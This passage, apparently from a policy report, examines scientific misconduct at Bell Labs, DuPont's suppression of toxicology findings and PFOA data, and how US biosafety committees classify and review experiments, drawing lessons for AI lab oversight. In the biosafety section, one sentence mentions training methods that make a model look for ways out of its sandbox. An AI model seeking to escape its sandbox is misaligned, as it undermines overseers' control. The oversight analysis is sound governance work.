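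*Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) describes an investigation into allegations about 25 papers with 20 co-authors. The committee selected 24 allegations for detailed study. Some were that the same data appeared as results from different materials or devices, and others were that measurements were too precise to be real or that results contradicted known physics. The committee sent questionnaires to all the co-authors, interviewed Schön and his three main collaborators, and analyzed the data files embedded in drafts of the papers. It could not check the original measurements because Schön had deleted almost all of them, reportedly for lack of computer memory. None of his working devices survived.

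The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases. It called six others troubling but found no compelling evidence of misconduct in them, and the remaining two had no clear connection to publications. In one of the worst cases, on superconductivity in a plastic, identical curves appeared several times in a single figure. Schön admitted to mistakes but disputed several findings, according to CBS News.

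The committee cleared every co-author of misconduct, although none of them had witnessed any of the most significant results. It found it harder to decide whether they should have checked more, because scientists had no agreed standard for a co-author's duties. The committee drew up a minimal set of principles and concluded that the co-authors had mostly met their responsibilities, but it left one case open.

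The report's executive summary contains no finding about managers. The laboratory's director of physical science research told Physics Today that managers had known of some problems since autumn 2001 but had put them down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. Brinkman, who headed research until he retired that autumn, denied that commercial pressure had played a part. He wrote that most managers were paying more attention to applied research and could be "accused of neglect in that sense". Schön had also done most of the work in Germany while he waited for a visa.

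Schön's poor record-keeping deserved more attention than it got. Bell Labs had long issued its scientists bound, numbered notebooks and expected a colleague to read and sign any entry that might lead to a patent. It also expected researchers to take their own measurements, so that they would notice anything unexpected. Schön therefore followed the laboratory's habits when he worked alone, but broke with them when he failed to keep proper records. A routine inspection of his notebooks and data files could have exposed the problem early, even if the inspector knew nothing about superconductors.

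Other scientists raised the alarm about Schön's work. Times Higher Education reported that a few people at Bell Labs became suspicious and got help from colleagues outside. Semiconductor Digest's *Bell physicist found responsible for misconduct in nano research* (2002) called the case the first of scientific misconduct in the laboratory's 77 years, but earlier misconduct may have gone undetected. Schön's papers were public, so physicists anywhere could compare his graphs and notice the duplicates. If an AI lab keeps a training run secret, outside researchers can't check it for problems that the lab's own reviewers miss.

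## DuPont's chemists and its toxicology laboratory

DuPont employed scientists to make discoveries it hoped to sell and, from the mid-1930s, others to find out whether its products and factories made people ill. DuPont's materials could kill its workers, so its history is better evidence than Bell Labs' of how a company treats researchers who report problems with a profitable product.

### Wallace Carothers and the 1927 research program

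In late 1926 Charles Stine, director of DuPont's chemical department, persuaded the company's executive committee to support fundamental research, according to the American Chemical Society's *Wallace Carothers and the Development of Nylon*. Few industrial firms then paid for research with no particular product in mind. Stine argued that it would raise DuPont's prestige, help it recruit chemists with doctorates and strengthen its ties with universities. A history of Carothers's work hosted by New Mexico Tech notes that he mentioned practical results last.

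Stine chose five fields, including polymerization, the linking of small molecules into long chains, and looked for leading chemists to run them. One was Wallace Carothers, a young instructor at Harvard. In November 1927, before he joined, Carothers wrote to DuPont proposing to build very large molecules by simple reactions, so that nobody could doubt their structure. He admitted in the letter, which Caveman Chemistry's *DuPont (Plastics)* reproduces, that the idea was "no doubt a little fantastic". He was choosing his own problem within a field DuPont had already picked. Soon after he started in 1928, he wrote to a friend that nobody asked how he was spending his time. DuPont also let him publish a long series of papers on polymers.

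In 1930 his group made both a synthetic rubber, later sold as neoprene, and the first strong synthetic fibers. The rubber came out of a request from his immediate supervisor, Elmer Bolton, who was looking for a synthetic rubber and had asked him to study a polymer of acetylene, according to the Plastics Hall of Fame. DuPont (2013) called the program's results in the early 1930s "spectacular".

Bolton replaced Stine as head of the department that year. *Science and Corporate Strategy* by David Hounshell and John Kenly Smith (1988), the standard history of DuPont's research, describes how Bolton turned the program toward products. The first fibers melted too easily for clothing, and Carothers had moved on to other questions. In 1934 Bolton urged him to return to fibers, and in February 1935 the group made the material DuPont later named nylon. Carothers died in 1937, before nylon went on sale.

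DuPont therefore gave Carothers a lot of freedom at first and directed him more closely once a product seemed likely, which is close to the best policy in the economic model of Aghion and his colleagues. One brilliant chemist's work can't prove the model right, and Stine's other fields produced nothing as famous as nylon. Managers could change Carothers's priorities without having to suppress his findings, because every result was either useful or harmless to DuPont.

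### Why DuPont built a toxicology laboratory

DuPont had made explosives since 1802 and was used to sudden dangers, but as it moved into chemicals, its workers began to suffer from slower ones. Some turned blue after handling nitro and amino compounds, and others had lead poisoning. In 1929 doctors were diagnosing bladder cancer in a growing number of workers at a dye plant, according to *Curbing the Toxic Work Environment* (2020), an article from Hagley, the museum and library that holds the laboratory's papers. DuPont's medical director, George Gehrmann, traveled to Germany, where dye workers had developed the same disease, and then recommended creating a research laboratory.

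The board agreed in July 1934. The Haskell Laboratory of Industrial Toxicology opened on January 22, 1935 with a staff of nine, according to Hagley's *Haskell Laboratory for Toxicology and Industrial Medicine records*. It stood on the site of DuPont's main research station, where Carothers's group made nylon five weeks later. At the dedication, the company's president, Lammot du Pont, predicted trouble with his own managers, saying the sales department would ask why the laboratory produced data that might make customers think DuPont's products were unsafe. DuPont proudly quoted the speech in *Haskell's Mission*, a brochure from about 1980.

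By the time of the brochure, Haskell had about 225 employees and belonged to the central research department, which reported to the executive committee. It advised the manufacturing departments on safe exposure levels, and its findings were "sometimes decisive" in whether DuPont made a compound at all. After one long test, the company dropped a flame retardant that had worked well on synthetic fibers. But Haskell could only recommend, and the departments that made and sold the chemicals ran the plants. In the early years, these departments paid for the tests they requested, so a manager who suspected a problem with a chemical could avoid both the cost and the bad news by not requesting a test.

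### Wilhelm Hueper and the dye workers

Wilhelm Hueper, a German-trained pathologist, visited DuPont's dye works while he was at the University of Pennsylvania. In 1932 he wrote to the company that its workers faced the same danger of bladder cancer as dye workers in Europe. He recalled in an interview that months later his superior passed on DuPont's answer that it had no cancer among its workers. About four months after that, he said, Gehrmann and a research director came to say that they had found 26 cases. *Workers Died of Dyes* (Nabavizadeh, Amend and Breyer, 2021) quotes this account. If Hagley's date of 1929 for the first diagnoses is right, DuPont's answer was false. In 1933 Gehrmann reported 25 cases among 532 workers whom doctors had examined with a cystoscope, a tube for looking into the bladder.

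Hueper joined Haskell in 1934. The main suspect was beta-naphthylamine, a chemical used to make dyes, but nobody had yet shown that it caused bladder cancer in animals. Other scientists had tried related chemicals on rabbits and mice without success. Hueper used female dogs because he thought dogs would process these chemicals more like humans do. He gave beta-naphthylamine to 16 dogs for two to three years, by injection and by mouth, and kept four others as controls. Thirteen of the 16 developed bladder tumors, the first time anyone had produced such tumors in an animal with a cancer-causing chemical.

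He also asked to see the dye plant again, now as an employee, and found dye materials scattered throughout it. When he reported this to executives, they restricted his access to the plant. According to Nabavizadeh and colleagues, DuPont also obstructed publication of his animal experiments and dismissed him in late 1937. The full study appeared in 1938.

DuPont disputed part of this. *Cancer Pioneer's Prediction Came True* (Sawyer, 1976) reports that a spokesman told the Washington Post that the company had warned its workers, and denied that it had failed to publish information on the subject. Gehrmann's 1933 figures support the denial, since they appeared in a medical journal within a year. They don't settle whether DuPont held back Hueper's experiments, which were much stronger evidence about the cause. The spokesman conceded that it "could be debated whether we took longer than we should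 have".

A former head of the National Cancer Institute, where Hueper later worked, told Sawyer that Hueper was usually right but abrasive, especially toward industry. His manner may help explain why he lost his job at DuPont, but it did not justify keeping a pathologist out of a plant where workers were getting cancer.

DuPont continued to make and use beta-naphthylamine until 1955. By its own account, it examined and treated workers and built closed production systems that cut exposure below what instruments of the time could measure. In 1947 a DuPont medical director wrote to his counterpart at Calco, another dye manufacturer, that "approximately 100%" of the first group of production workers had developed bladder tumors. Decades later, workers at the Calco plant gave a copy of the letter to the epidemiologist David Michaels, who printed it in his book *Doubt Is Their Product*. DuPont's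 lawyers had used the letter to end those workers' lawsuit, since it proved that DuPont had warned their employer.

In 1976 DuPont said that 339 of about 2,000 workers exposed between 1919 and 1955 had developed bladder cancer, roughly one in six. The true number was higher, because DuPont had not followed those who left the company. Scientific uncertainty can excuse only part of the delay. The International Labour Organization had named beta-naphthylamine and benzidine as the most likely causes in 1921, and DuPont continued production for 17 years after Hueper's paper.

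### PFOA and the 2005 settlement

In 1951 DuPont began to use perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), a detergent-like chemical, to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. More than 50 years later, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of withholding information about the chemical's risks. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, which EPA (2005) called the largest civil administrative penalty it had obtained under any federal environmental statute.

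DuPont had reasons for concern long before then. Its researchers found in 1961 that PFOA could enlarge the livers of rats and rabbits, according to Nathaniel Rich's 2016 article in The New York Times Magazine. DuPont's *1970 Teflon Tox Request* (1970) shows that the plastics department sent the chemical to Haskell for further testing in February 1970. In March 1981 the supplier, 3M, told DuPont that PFOA had been linked to eye defects in laboratory animals. DuPont then studied its own pregnant workers. The campaign group EWG says that two of seven exposed women had babies with eye defects and that DuPont did not report this to the agency. Seven births are too few to establish a cause, but after the warning from animal tests, the finding was a strong reason to look further.

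The federal case concerned other findings. US law requires a chemical company to tell EPA immediately about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. EPA's memorandum on the settlement describes what information DuPont had and how the agency eventually got it.

| Information | When DuPont had it | How EPA got it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests showing that PFOA passed from mother to fetus | 1981 | From a lawyer suing DuPont, 2001 |
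| Tap water near the plant above DuPont's own guideline | 1987, confirmed in 1988 and 1991 | From the same lawyer, 2001 |
| Rat inhalation studies of three other fluorinated chemicals | 1997 | From DuPont during settlement talks, December 2004 |
| Raised PFOA levels in the blood of 12 residents | Summer 2004 | From the same lawyer, September 2004 |

The blood tests were the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. In 1997 the EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont left the tests out of its reply. DuPont argued that the tests only confirmed animal data it had already submitted.

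The water results show most clearly how little an internal safety limit can achieve. DuPont's guideline for PFOA in drinking water was one part per billion. Haskell set the company's community exposure guidelines, which assumed that everyone, including the most sensitive people, would be exposed all day for life, according to an internal DuPont list of exposure limits. The company measured levels above the guideline in people's homes and didn't tell EPA. DuPont's lawyers and others had raised concerns about its handling of PFOA as early as 1984, according to *DuPont Shareholders Know More*, a report by a shareholder campaign.

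The penalty was small compared with what the law allowed. For the 1981 blood tests alone, EPA calculated a maximum of $25,000 a day for 5,709 days and $27,500 a day for another 1,495 days, or about $184 million. EPA settled for much less because a judge might have cut that to $6.1 million by treating the violation as less serious, or to $16.6 million by counting only the five years before the complaint. DuPont also agreed to spend $6.25 million on research and school science projects. ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA* reported that the company settled "without any admission of liability". A separate settlement with residents was to cost at least $108 million.

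By the time of the settlement, DuPont had begun to act on PFOA. It cut emissions of the chemical from its US plants by 98 percent over five years and offered its capture technology to other companies, according to EHS Today's *EPA, Courts, DuPont Examine Health Effects of PFOA*. EPA noticed that chemical companies sent it significantly more risk information after it filed its first complaint against DuPont in 2004.

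### Who controlled the evidence

Hueper was an expert, and the years-long experiment DuPont paid for gave the right answer. But the executives he warned decided whether he could enter the plant, when he could publish and whether he kept his job. Keeping him out made it harder for him to connect the tumors in his dogs with what workers were breathing and touching, and delaying publication kept the evidence from doctors and other manufacturers. Whatever DuPont's motive, his dismissal also gave his remaining colleagues a reason to be careful. The dismissals of AI safety staff in 2026 have raised the same concern.

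DuPont's managers didn't need to silence Haskell's scientists about PFOA. EPA's case was against the company and did not depend on whether the scientists had wanted to report their results. Haskell could measure a risk and set a guideline, but managers did not have to stop production or tell the public when the guideline was exceeded. OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 is better designed in this respect because it ties the most serious alerts to a pause, but the company still has to enforce the rule on itself.

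Moving a scientist out of the company doesn't guarantee independence either. Hueper joined the National Cancer Institute in 1948 and later accused health officials there of trying to censor his papers on occupational cancer. He said they defended at least one attempt as necessary for "harmonious relations with industrial management".

DuPont sometimes protected its own workers and left others exposed. By 1955 it knew that ortho-toluidine, another dye and rubber chemical, caused bladder cancer in laboratory animals, and it protected its employees from the chemical. DuPont did not warn Goodyear and other customers until 1977, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *High bladder cancer rate shrouds New York plant*. An AI lab could make a similar mistake by fixing a dangerous flaw in its own systems without telling the companies that use its models.

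### What DuPont's safety organization did well

DuPont was far better at preventing accidents. In 1975 it had one disabling accident for every four million hours worked, about one-fortieth of the rate for all industry and one-tenth of the rate in the chemical industry, according to DuPont's *Occupational Safety and Health* (1977). The company made each supervisor responsible for his employees' safety and did not accept any level of injury as normal. These are DuPont's own figures, but small differences in counting could not explain such a large gap.

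Making supervisors responsible works well when they see the results of their decisions. An explosion or a crushed hand is obvious the same day. But Hueper estimated that bladder cancer took about 15 years to appear. By then a supervisor could have moved on or retired, and no one would have seen the danger in the accident rate. DuPont acknowledged in 1977 that it needed to do more about long-term exposure. It had kept a registry of employees' cancers since 1956, and Mason's *Study of the DuPont Chambers Works Plant Bladder Cancer Screening Program* acknowledges that the company later opened its screening records to federal researchers.

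Haskell's scientists also published over 200 articles between 1935 and about 1980. They issued more than 10,000 reports in the same period, so most of their work reached only the people DuPont chose to show it to. Many of those reports were probably routine, but outsiders could not check which ones mattered.

In December 1974 Haskell's director, John Zapp, wrote to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, to say that chloroprene might cause cancer. Chloroprene is the raw material of neoprene, the rubber that came out of Carothers's research. NIOSH issued a bulletin about chloroprene five weeks later. Hueper could not have written to NIOSH when DuPont shut him out of the dye plant, because Congress did not create the agency until 1970.

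## How institutional biosafety committees work

In the United States, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) can forbid some gene-altering experiments at its own institution, whereas DuPont's toxicologists could only advise managers. IBCs date from 1976 and apply safety rules that NIH wrote after scientists asked for them. The rules separate experiments that can start at once from those that have to wait, and an AI lab would need to do the same.

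### From Asilomar to the first rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into a living cell, which copies the new DNA each time it divides. Nobody knew whether a foreign gene could make a harmless bacterium dangerous. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), by Talbot, who was an NIH official, describes the early history. In 1973 scientists at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy set up a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments and asking NIH to prepare guidelines.

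The voluntary moratorium lasted until February 1975, when 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They recommended going ahead with most experiments under two kinds of protection. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory with equipment such as sealed cabinets and air filters. Biological containment uses weakened organisms that are unlikely to survive if they get out. NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference ended, and NIH issued its Guidelines in the summer of 1976. The Guidelines banned some experiments, set containment levels for others and made local committees responsible for checking the work.

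That advisory committee's 14 original members were all scientists. Officials in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did not want to leave decisions about safety to scientists. Harvard University was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA, and in July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium.

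The city manager, James Sullivan, then appointed a review board of residents. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he said he had rejected a board that mixed supporters and opponents of the research, because they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of experts, because scientists were already divided and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. The members he chose included a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nurse and a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases. According to Talbot, none of the members had known anything about recombinant DNA.

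After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed by 9 votes to 0 in February 1977. Even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted in favor, as The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported. The residents had reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, but opponents could accept it more easily from them because they had no research of their own to protect. However, the residents had months to judge a general policy. A committee that decides on individual experiments every month needs more technical knowledge.

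### How researchers classify an experiment

Under the current edition of the Guidelines (NIH, April 2024), the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, makes the first decision. She begins with the organism's risk group. The four groups range from disease agents that do not make healthy adults ill (group 1) to those that cause serious or deadly disease for which there is usually no treatment (group 4).

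She then considers what she will do with the organism, since the same virus can be more dangerous in one experiment than in another. Researchers can grow dengue virus in a dish at biosafety level 2, but NIH recommends a higher level if they inject it into animals. The levels run from 1, which requires the least containment, to 4, which requires the most, and Anthropic later modeled its AI safety levels on them. The investigator also has to consider whether genes from several sources could be more dangerous together than separately. NIH acknowledges that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process", so for the riskier classes of work the committee has to approve her assessment as well.

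The answers put the experiment into one of six classes.

| Class | What has to happen before work starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Nothing under the Guidelines | Buying genetically modified mice |
| Registration | The investigator files a form as she starts, and the IBC reviews it afterward | Creating a low-risk strain of modified mice |
| Committee approval | The IBC approves | Adding a gene to yellow fever virus |
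| Human gene transfer | The IBC and all other responsible authorities approve | Testing a gene therapy on patients |
| NIH office approval | NIH's Office of Science Policy sets containment conditions, and the IBC approves | Cloning the gene for botulinum toxin |
| NIH director approval | NIH invites public comment and approves, and the IBC approves | Making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to treat it |

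A biologist who buys modified mice from a supplier does not have to tell the committee. If she creates a new low-risk strain herself, she files a signed form on the day she begins. The form lists the source of the DNA, the inserted sequences, the host organism, any protein she hopes to produce and the containment she will use. She can work while the committee reviews the project.

A researcher who wants to add a gene to yellow fever virus, which belongs to risk group 3, submits a form to her institutional biosafety committee and waits for its approval. The committee makes its own assessment of the containment level, usually level 3 for such work, and checks her laboratory, procedures and staff training. A researcher testing a gene therapy in patients needs approval from the committee at the hospital or clinic running the trial, as well as all other legally required authorizations.

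If the biologist wants to clone the gene for botulinum toxin, she needs approval from NIH as well as her own committee. This rule covers toxins that kill half of the animals given less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. NIH staff consult outside experts and set the conditions for the work. Experiments that create certain kinds of drug resistance get the most scrutiny. NIH publishes those proposals for at least 15 days of public comment, and its director may approve only work that presents "no significant risk to health or the environment".

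Researchers can prepare an experiment while they wait for the committee's decision. The Guidelines define the start of an experiment as the moment when someone puts the new DNA into an organism, cell or virus, so a biologist can plan the work and assemble the DNA in a test tube beforehand. An AI lab could similarly let a researcher write code and prepare tasks while reviewers consider her training run, so she would lose less time if they wrongly stopped it.

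If the Guidelines do not cover an experiment, the committee may not authorize it until NIH has decided on containment. An investigator who changes the DNA source or host organism must submit the change for review. Such a rule is useful because a project may become sensitive only after an unexpected result, as Bell Labs' transistor project did. Institutions can add their own precautions, and the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers who are unsure which class their work falls under to register it.

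Investigators do the triage themselves, so it takes almost none of the committee's time. But they could choose too lenient a class, by mistake or to avoid a delay. NIH reduces this risk by using criteria that someone else can check, such as the name of the organism, the strength of a toxin or the volume of a culture. AI labs have some equally clear measures, including the computing power a training run will use, but they have no comparable list of which training methods will make a model look for ways out of its sandbox.

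Even clear criteria do not help if an application leaves out the important fact. In one early case, a researcher applied to use DNA from a species without mentioning that the species could make a powerful nerve poison. A member of NIH's advisory committee happened to know the species, and the committee rejected the application. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, cites the case as an example of what expert review can catch before work begins.

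### Who sits on the committee

An IBC has at least five members, who together must know enough about recombinant DNA to judge whether an experiment is safe. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the health and environmental interests of the surrounding community. NIH also recommends including someone from the laboratory's technical staff, who may handle the organisms every day. Committees that review certain work with plants or animals need an expert in containing them.

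Institutions must appoint a biological safety officer if they work at biosafety level 3 or 4, grow more than 10 liters of culture, or study gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance would allow). The officer sits on the committee, inspects laboratories, investigates accidents, and advises researchers. Scientists can therefore get advice on their plans from someone who knows what the committee will ask.

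Members may not help review a project that they work on, expect to join, or have a direct financial interest in, except by answering the committee's questions. This rule does not remove every bias, since a biologist may hesitate to object to a colleague's project if that colleague will soon review hers. The two outside members are less likely to face that problem, but they may find the science harder to follow.

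Committees must vote in a meeting, whether in person, by phone or by video. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* rules out email votes because they would not allow for proper minutes or public attendance. NIH encourages institutions to open meetings to the public but does not require it. It advises committees not to meet without at least one outside member. The minutes must include the main points of discussion and the reasons for decisions, but need not attribute each remark to a speaker. Since June 2025, institutions have had to post the minutes online, after removing trade secrets and private information.

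Investigators and institutions must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within 30 days. Anyone else, including a technician or a neighbor, can report a violation. NIH can cut off funds for the project or for all recombinant DNA research at the institution. It can instead require the institution to get federal approval for each recombinant DNA project. One researcher's violation can therefore delay her colleagues' work, which gives them a reason to care whether she follows the rules.

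The Guidelines do not describe a formal way to appeal a committee's refusal. An investigator can ask NIH to exempt a type of experiment or to decide the containment level for work the Guidelines do not cover. These requests can settle a disagreement about the rules, but they do not help an investigator who thinks her committee has misjudged her laboratory.

### Biotechnology companies and voluntary compliance

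The first Guidelines applied only to institutions that received NIH money for recombinant DNA research, so most companies were free to ignore them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, several of them to extend the rules to industry, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. According to a clipping enclosed in *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (Fornell, 1977), every drug company that the trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News contacted that year said it was following the rules anyway, though the magazine had no evidence beyond these statements.

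*Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* explains that government officials had no legal power to force private laboratories to comply with the Guidelines. But they could offer faster handling of patent applications to companies that certified they were following the Guidelines, in whole or in part.

Compliance became more burdensome when companies wanted to move from research to production, because the Guidelines banned most cultures larger than 10 liters without NIH's permission. Genentech, a young California company, had made bacteria produce the human hormones insulin, somatostatin and growth hormone, its lawyer Thomas Kiley said in an interview archived by the Science History Institute. Eli Lilly developed the insulin into what Johnson, a scientist at Lilly, called the first human health product of the technology. Batches of 10 liters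 were too small to supply patients, so companies voluntarily asked NIH for permission to exceed the limit. By 1983, NIH had approved large-scale production of all three hormones and of interferon, an antiviral protein.

In January 1980 NIH added a section on voluntary compliance to the Guidelines. Companies could register experiments, ask for interpretations of the rules and have NIH confirm that their biosafety committees met its standards. By 1983, 51 companies had registered committees.

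Trade secrets were the main obstacle, because members of the public can request documents that a federal agency holds. Whale (1977), in *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*, had warned that early disclosure would practically destroy a company's chance of a patent. NIH therefore let companies show their records to a government information officer before submitting them. The officer returned the records if he or she thought the government would have to release them. The advisory committee also discussed companies' applications in closed meetings.

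Trade secret protection and secret sessions both made review less thorough. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a company could withhold important safety information by calling it a trade secret, even when officials disagreed. Some members of the advisory committee objected to secret sessions and stayed away, so the committee lost their expertise and criticism. AI labs that bring in outside reviewers face a similar tradeoff, since the most useful evidence about a training run may also be the most valuable to a competitor.

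NIH also relaxed its conflict-of-interest rule for companies. At a company that follows the Guidelines voluntarily, an employee may review a project in which she has a direct financial interest, as long as she does not work on it. Outside committee members with such an interest may not review the project. A start-up whose scientists all own shares could hardly form a committee without this exception, but it means most of the reviewers may profit if the project goes ahead. Internal reviewers at an AI lab that pays its staff partly in shares would have the same conflict of interest.

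In May 1979 the advisory committee voted 9–6, with six abstentions, for the principle that institutions without NIH funding should have to follow the rules. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, kept compliance voluntary. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because it gave companies a stamp of approval from a body with no power over them. NIH could not punish a company that broke the rules. The committee also reviewed large-scale production for more than a year before an expert in industrial fermentation joined.

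Companies nevertheless had reasons to comply. If a worker or neighbor sued, a court would probably treat the Guidelines as the standard of reasonable care, and a scandal might have persuaded Congress to pass a law. Drug makers also needed much of the same equipment to keep their products free of contamination. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules, but NIH had little ability to detect violations, because by late 1980 it was relying on each company's own committee to check whether production facilities met the standard. The Office also worried that companies entering the field later might take shortcuts, because they would be trying to catch up and had not lived through the period when a law seemed inevitable.

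### Local laws that bound companies

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH Guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever paid for them. It set a fine of $200 a day for violations and allowed the health commissioner to close a laboratory. Princeton, Berkeley, several other towns, New York State and Maryland also made the Guidelines compulsory.

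A later version, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), explicitly included corporations and required them to get a permit every year. Permit holders had to accept inspections, include a community member approved by a city health board on their biosafety committees, and send the city all of the committees' minutes. They had to report a dangerous release immediately, within 24 hours at most. The ordinance banned work at biosafety level 4. It also made the company's biosafety committee the final authority on the rules inside the company, so an executive who overruled the committee would have put the permit at risk.

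These laws didn't keep the industry away. Kendall Square in Cambridge became a center of biotechnology, and Cambridge Day credits the debates of 1976 with leading to the boom. That probably overstates the ordinance's role, since companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. But Cambridge's experience is good evidence that binding local rules don't necessarily drive research companies out.

### Relaxing the rules for whole classes of work

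Under the 1976 Guidelines, both the local committee and NIH had to review every permitted experiment before it began. Evidence soon suggested that this requirement was far too strict for most of the work. About 80 percent of the experiments used *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH also began funding experiments to measure the risks.

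In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the safest classes entirely. It also began letting anyone propose further changes, which the advisory committee discussed in public. NIH then revised the rules about every three months. By the end of 1980, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, researchers could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels, and fewer than 15 percent needed the local committee's approval in advance. About 97 percent no longer needed any federal registration or review.

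Committees usually met monthly, so a researcher who had just missed a meeting could wait weeks for permission to do a routine experiment. Once NIH moved her type of work to a lower class, she could start immediately and change direction as results came in. She also no longer had to persuade reviewers of the same point each time. The scientists Bailyn interviewed complained most about these repeated approvals. The change also let committees spend their meetings on the few experiments that might be dangerous.

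The early caution delayed some work. Two European groups got a head start of about a year on cloning hepatitis B virus while the United States banned it, and some drug companies lost time because they had to build better containment facilities. Relaxing the rules also had a drawback, since NIH stopped collecting the documents that had allowed it to compare committees' decisions and notice inconsistent ones.

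By the mid-1980s, scientists had done between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments without anyone falling ill, according to an estimate quoted by the National Academies. If 100,000 similar experiments cause no harm, the chance that the next one will is probably below about 3 in 100,000. At a risk of 3 in 100,000, reviewers using the formula for weighing false stops against missed hazards should stop an experiment only if an accident would be more than about 33,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay. A pandemic could easily be that harmful. The safety record alone was not enough to justify the exemptions, and the biological reasons for thinking that K-12 could not start an epidemic were just as important. The record is also weak evidence about the most dangerous experiments, because researchers had done them rarely and under strict containment.

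Relaxing rules for a whole class of experiments works best when the experiments in that class stay similar. An E. coli K-12 experiment in 1980 used nearly the same bacterium as one in 1976, so four years of safe results were relevant to it. An AI lab may train a much more capable model every few months, so a long record of safe experiments with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one. The lab could still exempt work on small models whose abilities it has measured well.

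NIH has tightened the rules when a new technique raised concerns. NIH (2024) set minimum containment requirements, effective September 2024, for research on gene drives, which could spread through a wild population after a single escape. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed a policy that would cover all biohazards, including those that involve no genetic engineering, and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

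## How well biosafety committees have performed

Nobody knows how many accidents institutional biosafety committees have prevented. Campaigners and researchers have instead checked whether committees met, kept minutes and had enough staff, and investigators have reconstructed a few serious failures. The evidence suggests some committees review projects carefully, but it also shows that for decades an institution could run a poor committee, or none, without NIH noticing.

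### The 2004 request for minutes

In January 2004 Edward Hammond, who directed the Sunshine Project, a small group opposed to biological weapons, began faxing biosafety committees across the country. He requested the minutes of their last two meetings, which NIH required them to give to anyone who asked. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) puts the number of committees at 390, and The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* puts it at 439.

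*Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005) reports that 82 percent of public universities and 79 percent of private ones replied, but only 45 percent of biotechnology companies did. Two-thirds of the public universities and 57 percent of the private ones produced minutes that showed a committee reviewing projects.

*Mandate for Failure*, Hammond's report of his findings, rated fewer than 5 percent of the committees "adequate". But Hammond was campaigning for stricter oversight, set the standard himself, and was rating openness to the public. A committee that keeps bad records may still review projects carefully. Rockefeller University supplied one set of minutes for four and a half years, but told Field that its committee had reviewed 161 projects in that time and had polled members electronically. The Medical College of Wisconsin said it had reviewed 222 projects, but its only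 records of those reviews were approval letters. NIH did not specify in its rules how committees should meet, and its staff sent out guidance on minutes only after Hammond had begun making his requests.

Other replies are harder to excuse. A biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii sent minutes of two meetings and later acknowledged that he had written them from memory for Hammond. Hammond (2007) reports in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, submitted to Congress, that Utah State University said its committee had approved at least 48 projects before anyone had organized the committee. The Institute for Genomic Research admitted to NIH that it had not reviewed nine projects, some involving the bacteria that cause plague and other dangerous diseases. NIH let the institute review them afterward and closed the case with a letter of thanks. These are the institutions' own admissions,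 so they are stronger evidence than Hammond's ratings.

In 2006 Hammond compared committee minutes with public databases of research grants at 100 institutions that had laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest. He could find reviews of all the grants that seemed to need such a laboratory at only two institutions, and at 27 he found no reviews of these grants. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because another 32 institutions had no such grants in the databases, and most minutes did not routinely name the organisms. A committee could have reviewed a project that Hammond was unable to match to a grant, although the public could not check whether it had.

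Companies did worse. Only five of the 20 largest independent biotechnology companies had a committee registered with NIH, and Merck, Pfizer and DuPont had all dropped out of the system. Two of the 20 gave Hammond their minutes, and both were based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a city ordinance made the NIH rules compulsory. When he complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to share theirs, 17 of them left the register. Companies had much less reason to stay registered once Congress stopped threatening to make the rules compulsory for them.

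Researchers without Hammond's agenda found similar weaknesses. Undark reported that in surveys of hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010, many respondents were not training their members or were approving some projects without the full committee. Nearly 30 institutions in the 2010 survey had no formal process to ensure that relevant experiments reached the committee. The true figures may be worse, since an institution with no working committee is less likely to answer a survey about it.

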